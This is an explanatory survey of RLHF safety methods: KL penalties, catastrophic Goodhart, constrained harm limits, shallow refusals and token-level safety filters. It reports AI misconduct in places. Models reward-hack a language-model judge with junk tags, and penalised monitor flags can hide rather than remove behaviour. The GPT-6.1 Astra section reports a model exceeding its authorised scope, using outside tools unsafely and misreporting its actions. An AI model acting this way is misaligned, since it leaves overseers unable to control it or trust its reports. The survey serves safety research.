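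### When rare errors are enormous

The limit of σ√(2K) fails if the reward model occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose the reference model writes a certain useless output once in a million responses, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 10,000. All other rewards are near zero. A policy that writes this output 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a KL divergence of

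0.01 · log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

This small change raises the average reward by about 100. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, no policy this close to the reference model could gain more than about 0.4. The penalty weight β would have to exceed about 1,200 for the penalty to outweigh the gain in reward. With β = 1, the optimal policy writes the useless output almost every time.

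Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) generalise this kind of example in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X, and ask what happens as training raises U.

The answer depends on how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Financial returns are a standard example. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

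If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. In the proof, the policy raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above a threshold t to c/t, where c is any chosen gain. Because these rewards exceed t, the average rises by at least about c when t is large.

If F(t) is the original probability that the reward exceeds t, the KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/F(t)). For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For a light-tailed reward with F(t) = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t and the divergence stays near c.

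If the true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model can hardly change the average utility. Almost all of the gain in reward then comes from error, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This result holds even if the error depends on the utility. For a heavy-tailed reward, Z in the earlier solution becomes infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum at any β.

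Their light-tailed result is more encouraging but needs more assumptions. The error and the utility must be light-tailed and independent of each other, and the utility must have no upper limit. Under these conditions, lowering β towards zero raises the true utility of the ideal policy without limit.

It matters here whether the reward's error is independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normally distributed around zero. The reward has no error for very good and very bad outputs, but its errors for mediocre ones vary widely in size. The errors average zero at every level of utility, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the highest rewards go mostly to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher reward brings average utility back to zero.

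They looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with seven billion. The smaller model's rewards for 30,000 random token sequences were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one scored only 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the chat model would almost never write it. Using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. In the worked example, the reward rises by about 100 for 0.08 nats, so the search found nothing comparable in these models. But it covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and tests on two older models are weak evidence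 about current ones.

Overoptimisation should not occur if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of response quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that lead a reward model to score a response too highly also make the response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

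The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Training might instead raise the reward, the divergence and true utility together. A bounded reward removes the problem. If no reward can exceed 10, the 1% policy in the example gains only 0.1. However, clipping rewards can cause trouble when the large values are real. If a trading program's rewards were clipped, training would penalise a ruinous loss no more than a merely bad one.

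### What recent training recipes do with the penalty

Much recent reinforcement learning uses checkable rewards, which come from a program that compares the model's final answer with the known solution. Such a program makes fewer mistakes than a learned reward model, which weakens the main reason for a KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty in 2025 for tasks with rule-based rewards. The Kimi team kept it to make training more stable.

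Their own experiments support making the choice depend on the reward. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, the school maths problems, with either an answer-checking program or a language model as the judge. The judge had 1.5 billion parameters and could see the correct answer. The table gives the true accuracy on test problems, in per cent:

| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
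|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When the program was the judge, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and barely changed the larger model's. When a language model was the judge, the larger model's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the penalty but reached 55.5% with it. Without the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues saw models add excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which fooled the judge. Penalising what a monitor flags can remove the signs it detects without stopping the underlying behaviour.

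The penalty also helped with a learned reward model. A three-billion-parameter model beat reference answers 44.2% of the time without it and 52.8% with it. Both versions used early stopping, so the penalty added a benefit beyond early stopping, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

The last column shows the alternative that Ackermann and colleagues propose. It penalises steepness, meaning how sharply the average reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly. They reason that reward errors often form narrow peaks, where a small change in the output loses the undeserved reward. The method leaves the model free to move far from the reference model, but it does not protect against an error that covers a broad range of outputs. They tested the method themselves, on models with at most three billion parameters.

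Training on a checkable reward can still make a model worse at some problems. On a set of harder maths problems, a model trained without any penalty improved at every level of difficulty for 250 steps. By step 1,000 its accuracy on the hardest fifth had fallen from 15.2% to 14.3%, while its accuracy on the easiest had risen slightly. The program graded the answers correctly, but the model was trained to raise its average reward, which can increase even when accuracy on the hard problems falls.

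Some recipes keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the current model after a fixed number of steps, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each stage instead of in total. In theory, the ideal policy after i stages is the same as the ideal policy after a single stage with β/i. On a summarisation task, these resets raised one model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, which lowering β alone could not match. They made no real difference for another model.

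How software applies the penalty also matters. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, examined two common estimates of the KL divergence. The simple estimate adds up the log-ratios log(π/a) of the tokens in a sampled response. The other, common in GRPO, adds up a/π − 1 − log(a/π). Both give the right divergence on average, but that does not mean they push the parameters in the right direction. Software can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it directly to the training loss:

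| Estimate | Where it enters | Correct direction on average | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| Simple | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| GRPO's | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| GRPO's | Loss | No | Stable |

Putting the simple estimate in the loss has exactly zero effect on average, so it adds noise to training without penalising the model. GRPO's usual version was stable but less accurate than the simple estimate in the reward. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths with β = 0.05, switching to the simple estimate in the reward raised scores by a relative 6% on maths and 19% on science questions.

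In both stable versions, smaller values of β gave higher scores on the training task, which is consistent with dropping the penalty for checkable rewards. But the penalty helped when training ran asynchronously, that is, when the model learned from responses written by its earlier versions. Large training runs often work this way to save time. Without the penalty, such training became unstable, but a β of only 0.005 steadied it.

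The penalty is also useful when the goal is to change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) uses checkable rewards to make a model unlearn material, and a KL penalty to keep it from drifting too far from the original model. The original model still contains the unwanted material, so the penalty also discourages some of the intended change.

Checkable rewards do not remove this limitation, because checking programs make mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training with a checker that accepts some wrong answers. A KL penalty limits how much more often the trained model can exploit these errors than the reference model does, but it can't steer the model towards correct answers, because it depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to outputs. The chance of exploitation stays low only if it was low in the reference model and the KL divergence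 is small. An output that the reference model writes once in a million responses can become 9.5% of all responses with a KL divergence of 1 nat.

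## Harm limits trained into chat models

When a single reward covers both helpfulness and harm, a very helpful answer can score well even if it is harmful, and the KL penalty doesn't prevent this. Since 2023, researchers have therefore given harm its own score and trained chat models to keep that score within a limit. Some methods apply the limit to the average score across responses, some apply it to every training example, and others let a small share of the examples exceed it.

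### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. A person choosing the better reply must weigh helpfulness against harm. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge the two separately. The crowdworkers first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

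A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. A second network, the cost model, was trained on the harmlessness rankings to give more harmful replies higher scores. The safe and unsafe labels set its zero point, so harmful replies should score above zero and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues started from a strict goal: to maximise the average reward while keeping the cost of every response to every prompt at or below zero. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead:

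maximise E[r(y)] subject to E[c(y)] + d ≤ 0

Here r is the reward, c is the cost, and d is a margin that the developers choose. The average cost must be at most −d, so a larger margin makes the limit stricter.

A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit. The model trains on r(y) − λ · c(y), and λ changes as training goes on. In the simplest version, each update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (average cost + d))

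where η is a small step size. Dai and colleagues use a moving average of the cost, which smooths out unusual batches.

Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question has a reward of 5 and a cost of 4, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.5, the answer scores 3 and the refusal 1, so training favours the answer. If the average cost stays above the limit, λ keeps rising, and once it passes about 0.83 the refusal scores higher. When the average cost falls below the limit, λ falls too, which discourages the model from refusing more than the limit requires.

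Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open model that gave both harmless and harmful replies. Human evaluators judged the result significantly more helpful and less harmful than the original. The method also balanced the two goals better than training with a fixed weight did. After the first round, the model handled most of the original safety prompts well, so the researchers had people search for new ones, and they found some that still led to harmful replies.

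### What an average allows

Suppose a model writes 100 responses, of which 99 have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50. The average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero because the harmless responses offset the harmful one. A margin of 0.5 would rule out this set, but not the same set with a worst cost of +49.

The limit also allows many smaller violations. If 49 responses have a cost of +1 and 51 have a cost of −1, the average is −0.02, although nearly half of the responses count as harmful.

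Like the reward, the cost comes from comparisons, so it measures how likely people are to find a response more harmful than a borderline one, not how much damage the response would do. A cost of 50 would mean people are almost certain to find the response worse than borderline, not that it would do fifty times as much damage as a response with a cost of 1.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three later methods that change the form of the limit. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, RAD places its limit on the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO solves the problem with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning.

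### A penalty that starts at the limit

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the limit on the average but replace the changing multiplier with a fixed weight. The penalty applies only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

maximise E[r(y)] − λ · max(E[c(y)] − d, 0)

In this formula, d is the limit, so a larger d is more lenient. This kind of penalty solves the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, which no fixed weight on all of sin x could solve. If the penalty applies only to the part of sin x above 0.5, every weight above about 1.73 gives the right answer, 30 degrees.

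The method, CS-RLHF, comes with a proof that a large enough penalty weight λ keeps the average cost close to the limit. The best model under the penalty must score at least as well as the best model within the limit, which incurs no penalty. The first model's penalty therefore can't exceed the extra reward it gets over the second. If rewards lie between 0 and R, that extra reward is at most R, so the average cost exceeds the limit by at most R/λ. Pandit and colleagues state this bound for rewards between −R and R, but the extra reward can then be as large as 2R, so the bound should be 2R/λ.

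If R is 10 and λ is 100, the excess is at most 0.1, which is large given that costs in CS-RLHF run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). Lowering that bound to 0.01 requires a λ of 1,000. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and do not work out R, so the theorem can't be used to calculate a bound for the models they trained. It also applies to the best possible model, which training may not find.

They also trained a new cost model because they consider the one in Safe RLHF unreliable. Five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels. Every comparison marks one response as more harmful, even if both are harmless, which can push a harmless response's score above zero. The older cost model also reacts to individual words. A novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the reply was to call a locksmith or wait. The older model scored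 this reply 0.80, which counts as unsafe, while the new one scored it 0.05.

The new cost model is a classifier trained only on safe and unsafe labels, and it agrees with human judgements about 92% of the time. Its scores can't be negative, so a harmless response can no longer cancel a harmful one. With a limit of 0.05, for example, at most 10% of responses can have a cost above 0.5, since a larger share would push the average over the limit. But the labels count any information that could assist harm as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose, so a model trained on them may refuse legitimate questions.

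Human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a modest lead, and a preference rate doesn't measure how many responses were harmful. Despite the word "certifiable" in the title, Pandit and colleagues state that the method ensures safety in expectation, not for each sample. They argue that a limit on every sample would make training depend on the single worst violation and become brittle.

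### A limit for every training prompt

A rare kind of prompt hardly affects an average, so a model can satisfy an average limit while failing on that kind of prompt nearly every time. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set pointwise constraints, which apply to each training example separately. In their safety task, the model has to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model on ordinary requests, subject to two rules:

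- For every unsafe prompt in the training set, the probability of a refusal must be at or above one threshold.
- For every safe prompt in the training set, the probability of a refusal must be at or below another.

The second rule prevents the model from satisfying the first by refusing everything.

Each example has its own multiplier, which rises while the model breaks the rule on that example. Once a multiplier settles, however, it works like a fixed weight, and no fixed weight solved the cosine problem. Hounie and colleagues therefore add a squared penalty for exceeding the limit. In the cosine problem, a large enough squared penalty makes 30 degrees the lowest point of the curve. In their experiments, the version with the squared penalty also did better than multipliers alone.

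Some examples may be mislabelled or may conflict with the main task. The method can relax the limit for these examples, but each relaxation adds a penalty proportional to its square. One relaxation of 10 adds the same penalty as a hundred relaxations of 1, so training discourages large relaxations more than small ones. The developers set the weight of this penalty, and unless that weight is infinite, the pointwise limit is again a soft penalty.

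Hounie and colleagues tested the method on small language models in safety, tool-calling and document-ranking tasks. They report fewer severe violations with little loss of performance.

Even a pointwise limit with no exceptions applies to the probability of an output rather than to the output itself. If the limit required the model to refuse with a probability of at least 0.95, the model could still respond in some other way up to 5% of the time.

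### A limit on how many examples get worse

Developers often fine-tune a finished chat model for a new task, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data is harmless. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use a chance constraint to limit how many safety examples get worse. For each example, they compare the log-probability of a known safe response before and after fine-tuning. In their experiments, a drop of more than 0.1 nats, or about a tenth of the response's original probability, counts as a violation. At most 5% of the examples may have a violation.

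The limit allows up to 250 of 5,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, to get worse by more than the threshold. Hounie and colleagues object that limits of this kind count every violation equally, however large.

This objection applies less to the version that Entesari and Fazlyab train with. A count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which gives training no slope to follow, so they replace it with a ramp that is never lower than the count. With their settings, the ramp equals ten times any fall in log-probability and is zero for any rise. Keeping its average at or below 0.05 therefore limits the average fall to 0.005 nats, with rises counted as zero.

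Training therefore still controls an average, but an improvement on one example can't make up for a loss on another. At most 5% of examples can lose more than 0.1 nats, because a larger share would push this average over 0.005. One of the 5,000 examples could still lose 25 nats if no other example got worse, which would make its safe response about 70 billion times less likely.

The method checks each training step and changes it only if the limit is at risk, making the smallest change that respects the limit. This needs no multiplier or penalty weight. However, the guarantee assumes exact measurements over all the safety examples, while training estimates them from small batches. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the resulting noise can lead to violations and suggest a safety margin.

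In reported tests on three open models with four to nine billion parameters, using data in which half of the examples were harmful, the defence consistently outperformed seven others. However, a lower probability for the known safe response is an imperfect sign of danger, because the model may have come to prefer a different safe wording.

The methods apply their limits to different data:

| Method | What the limit applies to | Data it covers |
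|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | The model's own responses to the training prompts |
| CS-RLHF | Average cost, with a penalty only above the limit | The model's own responses to the training prompts |
| Pointwise constraints | Probability of a refusal | Each safe and unsafe prompt in the training set, with learned exceptions |
| Chance constraints | Share of examples whose safe response became less likely | 5,000 pairs of prompts and safe responses |

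Developers can't test a model in advance on the prompts that people will write after release, so they have to estimate how well a limit will carry over to them. Entesari and Fazlyab kept 700 harmful prompts for testing. If a model passed all 700, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 0.43%, at the 95% confidence level. That bound would not apply to prompts of a different kind.

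### Refusals that depend on their first words

All of these methods score or constrain whole responses, but refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), using 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model of similar size began 96.7% with "I am unable".

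They also compared the chat models with their base models (the versions before chat and safety training) at every token of harmful answers to the same instructions. The KL divergence between the two was much higher at the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the chat models' probabilities were close to those of the base models.

A short refusal is enough because base models already tend to continue one. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase, but such refusals can fail if a response begins differently.

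Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn how to recover once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin with half of a harmful answer and then change their minds. Reinforcement learning scores the model on its own responses, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, the model rarely practises recovering. The figures come from models that are now old, so they may not hold exactly for current ones.

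One of the two remedies Qi and colleagues propose is to add training examples in which a response starts with harmful content and then turns into a refusal. This made the model differ more from the base model at later tokens and often made its refusals more robust.

The second is a penalty for use when someone fine-tunes a chat model for another task. Such fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the first few tokens most, so the penalty is stronger on those tokens. It keeps their probabilities close to those of the original chat model and leaves later tokens freer to change, whereas the usual KL penalty has the same weight at every position. Qi and colleagues found that their version reduced the damage that fine-tuning did to refusals. But it only preserves existing refusals and does not extend their effect to later tokens.

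### Why training concentrates on the opening

Two analyses from 2026 explain the pattern mathematically. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers training that lowers the expected harm of a finished response and includes a KL penalty. Let hₜ be that expected harm once the model has written t tokens, similar to the chance of a valid ending in the bit-string examples. Young proves that the training signal at position t depends on how much hₜ varies with the choice of token at that position.

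For example, suppose that a model complies with a dangerous request in 10% of its responses, and that all of these responses are harmful and all refusals are harmless. Before the first token, the expected harm is 0.1. If the first token shows whether the response is a refusal, the expected harm becomes either 0 or 1 and stays there. Later tokens receive no signal to reduce harm, and the KL penalty holds them at the base model's probabilities. Young calls the last position that affects the harm score the "harm horizon".

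If the second token could still make a compliant response harmless, it would receive some signal, but only from the 10% of responses that comply. That signal shrinks as the model learns to refuse more often, which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' explanation.

The analysis treats harm as a known score for a finished response to a fixed prompt. Its result about the trained model's KL divergence also assumes a small weight on harm and separate parameters for each position. A real model uses the same parameters at every position, so training on the first token can also change its predictions for later ones. Young accepts that the theorem shows where in a response training applies pressure, not where behaviour changes.

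Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, start from the base model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun. They assume that after enough tokens of either a refusal or a harmful answer, the model gives the next token a probability close to 1. The softmax is almost flat at such probabilities, so the later tokens of an example refusal contribute almost nothing to training. They prove this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO at the start of training.

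Their measurements support a weaker version of the assumption. They tested two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on the correct token's score is 1 minus the token's probability, so at 0.5 it is still half its maximum.

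That makes the later signal weaker but doesn't remove it. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings mean the same thing. If so, the remaining signal may mostly teach the model how to phrase a refusal it would have continued anyway.

### Training a model to recover

Both analyses lead to the conclusion that training has to include responses that have already gone wrong. Young adds a recovery penalty, which applies at every position after a harmful beginning. It penalises the model for giving a low probability to words that could turn the response around, such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the best solution multiplies the odds of such a word at position t by

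exp(μ · γ^(t−1))

Here μ is the strength of the penalty, and γ is a number up to 1 that controls how quickly the penalty fades. Suppose the base model gives recovery words a probability of 0.1% and μ is 5. If γ is 1, the probability rises to about 13% at every position. If γ is 0.9, the probability is only about 0.2% at the twentieth token.

The formula makes recovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If recovery words are very unlikely in the base model, the penalty has to be much stronger, which moves the model further from what it learned before. Young warns that this could reduce fluency or knowledge. Stopping midway may also be worse than finishing a response and adding context. The argument is theoretical, and nobody knows whether a real model could learn to recover from every kind of harmful beginning.

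Lyu and colleagues train models to recover throughout a response, not only near its start. In each round, they look for a point from which the current model is most likely to continue harmfully, then train it to return to a refusal from there. Their first implementation picks the worst of several randomly chosen points. They report that it made models more robust but describe it as a starting point for further work.

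### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Limits on behaviour are harder to define for agents than for chat replies, because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user has authorised. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model went ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Jain also said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off.

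The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain says it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This resembles the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in Safe RLHF, because a reward for persistence also favours an agent that ignores a boundary in its way. The news reports don't describe OpenAI's training objective, so the case doesn't test any particular method above.

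OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, published at the start of September, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. However, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The next version did worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within scope.

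OpenAI planned to look for the cause and to keep the same base model for later versions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company would use further reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. That is another soft incentive, but the decision to withhold the model worked as a hard rule because users could not encounter any of its violations, though they also did not get its improvements.

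OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The launch coverage focuses on capabilities and prices and does not make clear how the new model performs on the tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (InfoCity, 2026) reports that the company also extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests because the new models had reached higher risk levels, including "critical" for cybersecurity.

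## Chat safety enforced token by token with a learned safety estimate

Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so it gives little protection once a harmful answer has begun. A program that checks every token could step in at any point. An exact checker does this for JSON, but no program can determine for certain whether a half-written chat reply will become harmful. Researchers have therefore trained networks to estimate the risk, and they use the estimates either to ban risky tokens or to make them less likely.

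### Estimating safety from a partial response

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a partial response as the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model continues as usual. This is h from the bit-string examples, with "safe" in place of "valid".

Their value estimate comes from a small three-layer network that reads the language model's internal state after each token. To train it, they drew 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and had Llama 3.1 8B label each finished response as safe or unsafe. The network learned to predict that label from every position in the response.

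The estimates are useful but rough. With a cutoff of 0.5, they caught between 53% and 78% of unsafe responses, depending on the dataset and the part of the response. The predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

### Removing a token or making it less likely

Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues propose, works like a mask. It removes every token whose value is below a threshold c and rescales the rest. The soft alternative keeps every token but multiplies its probability by an exponential of its value before rescaling. With V(sv) for the value of the text s followed by token v:

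q(v | s) ∝ a(v | s) · exp(λ · V(sv))

The weight λ controls how strongly the method favours safer tokens. The rule has the same form as the ideal solution in reward training, with 1/λ in place of β.

Suppose the model is choosing between three tokens:

| Token | Model | Value | Filter, c = 0.5 | Reweighting, λ = 2 | Reweighting, λ = 10 | Constrained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.9 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 0.845 | 0.684 |
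| B | 0.300 | 0.8 | 0.333 | 0.284 | 0.155 | 0.304 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.023 | 0.00005 | 0.013 |

The filter removes C and leaves the odds of A to B at two to one. Reweighting with λ = 2 leaves C with a probability of 2.3%. Raising λ to 10 nearly eliminates C but also raises the odds of A to B to more than five to one, even though both tokens usually lead to safe responses.

The constrained target, in the last column, multiplies each probability by the value itself. It keeps C at 1.3% because one in ten of C's continuations is safe. The filter discards those safe continuations along with the unsafe ones.

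A threshold on the value also doesn't require every response to be safe. Token B passes the filter even though 20% of its continuations are unsafe, so the filter has to catch those at later tokens.

### What the filter guarantees

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering by the true value never makes a response less likely to be safe. In the example, the filter raises the chance of a safe response from 0.79 to 0.87, even if the model then continues unfiltered. The proof applies the same reasoning at every step, working back from the last token.

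If the filter used the true value, every filtered response would be safe for any prompt whose starting value is at or above the threshold. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, so any positive threshold rejects the token that would complete an unsafe response. An acceptable alternative always exists, because the value before a token is the average of the values after it, and at least one token must lead to a value at least as high as that average. A learned estimate loses this guarantee because it can score an unsafe response too highly.

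Their second result limits needless interventions, in which the filter changes a response that would have been safe anyway. If the model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of its safe responses whose value ever falls below c is at most

[c / (1 − c)] · [(1 − p) / p]

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the limit is 11%. Raising the threshold c to 0.8 raises the limit to 44%. If the model answers a prompt safely only half of the time, the limit at c = 0.5 is 100%, so it is uninformative.

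The proof uses the ratio of the current odds that a response is unsafe, (1 − V)/V, to the starting odds. Among responses that end safely, this ratio starts at 1 and its average stays at 1. A non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. If V starts at p = 0.9, it falls below 0.5 only when the ratio exceeds 9, which happens in at most one safe response in nine.

This limit also depends on the true value, so in practice the researchers set the threshold from data. They collect safe responses that the model wrote without a filter and record the lowest value estimate in each. They then choose the highest threshold at which the filter would interrupt no more than a set share of these responses, which we can call the intervention budget. One dataset had about 860 safe responses, so a 5% budget allows at most 42 of them to have an estimate that falls below the threshold.

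The calibrated limit holds for any value estimate, as long as later prompts and responses come from the same source as the calibration data. A poor estimate forces a lower threshold, which makes the filter weaker. The limit restricts interference with safe responses, but not how many unsafe ones get through. It also may not hold for prompts written to defeat the filter, since they would come from a different source.

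### Results on three safety datasets

In practice, the program draws a token and checks it. If the token fails, the program draws 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes. If all of them fail, it uses the candidate with the highest value estimate, even though that token is below the threshold, so the filter is not a strict mask.

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with controlled decoding, a version of the exponential method that reweights a sample of candidate tokens. The results without added noise were (harmless responses in per cent):

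| Dataset | No intervention | Reweighting, λ = 0.2 | Filter | Filter's intervention budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 65% |

With standard errors of about two points, the filter's lead is clear on PKU-SafeRLHF but could be due to chance on the other two datasets. The settings also favour the filter. The researchers chose them to give both methods similar safety thresholds, but 0.2 was the smallest λ they tried anywhere. In the three-token example, a λ of 0.2 lowers C only from 10% to 8.7%. The filter's budgets, by contrast, let it disturb up to 45%, 65% or 85% of safe responses. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers advise against a budget as high as 85%.

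Results for a range of budgets on HH-RLHF show what the added safety costs (all but the last column in per cent):

| Intervention budget | Responses left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Used the fallback | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | 83.0 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 69 |
| 25 | 64 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 65 |
| 45 | 44 | 93.5 | 45.0 | 4.5 | 62 |
| 65 | 31 | 96.0 | 43.0 | 9.5 | 57 |
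| 85 | 13 | 96.0 | 42.0 | 68.0 | 45 |

With a budget of 5%, the filter left most responses unchanged and did not measurably improve safety. Most of the safety gain required changing at least a third of all responses. The loss of helpfulness is harder to interpret because complying with a harmful request is scored as helpful and refusing it as unhelpful, so some of the loss is intended.

Across a range of settings, the filter's responses stayed closer to the model's own than those of the rival methods, all of which changed every response. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the rivals did, and sometimes better, though it showed no advantage in that balance on PKU-SafeRLHF.

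The same Llama model that supplied the training labels also judged the results. If it wrongly labels some kinds of harmful response as safe, the value estimate learns the same error, and the evaluation counts those responses as successes. The researchers compared its judgments with their own on 280 examples and agreed on 256 (91.4%). An independent judge would have made the results more convincing.

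Filtering can also turn a safe reply into an unsafe one. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unfiltered model disapproved and suggested reading about the history of the name. The filtered reply was the same for two sentences, then diverged at a single word and described what the device contains. This can happen because a token with a high safety value can still lead to a harmful ending.

### A safety budget for each response

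Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, take a different approach. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each response a fixed safety budget and tracks how much of it remains. A cost model scores the text as the language model writes it, and the remaining budget z changes with each token:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cost of token t) / γ

The budget starts at 10 in the experiments. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so discounting makes little difference over a few tokens. If three tokens in a row had costs of 3, 4 and 5, the budget would fall from 10 to about 7, then 3, then −2. Once the budget reaches zero, the response receives an infinite penalty, however helpful it is. This limit applies to each response separately, unlike the one in Safe RLHF, which applies to the average cost.

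In the title, "almost surely" has its mathematical meaning, "with probability one". If a response that breaks the budget had any positive probability, the infinite penalty would make the average penalty infinite, so a policy with a finite average penalty stays within the budget with probability one.

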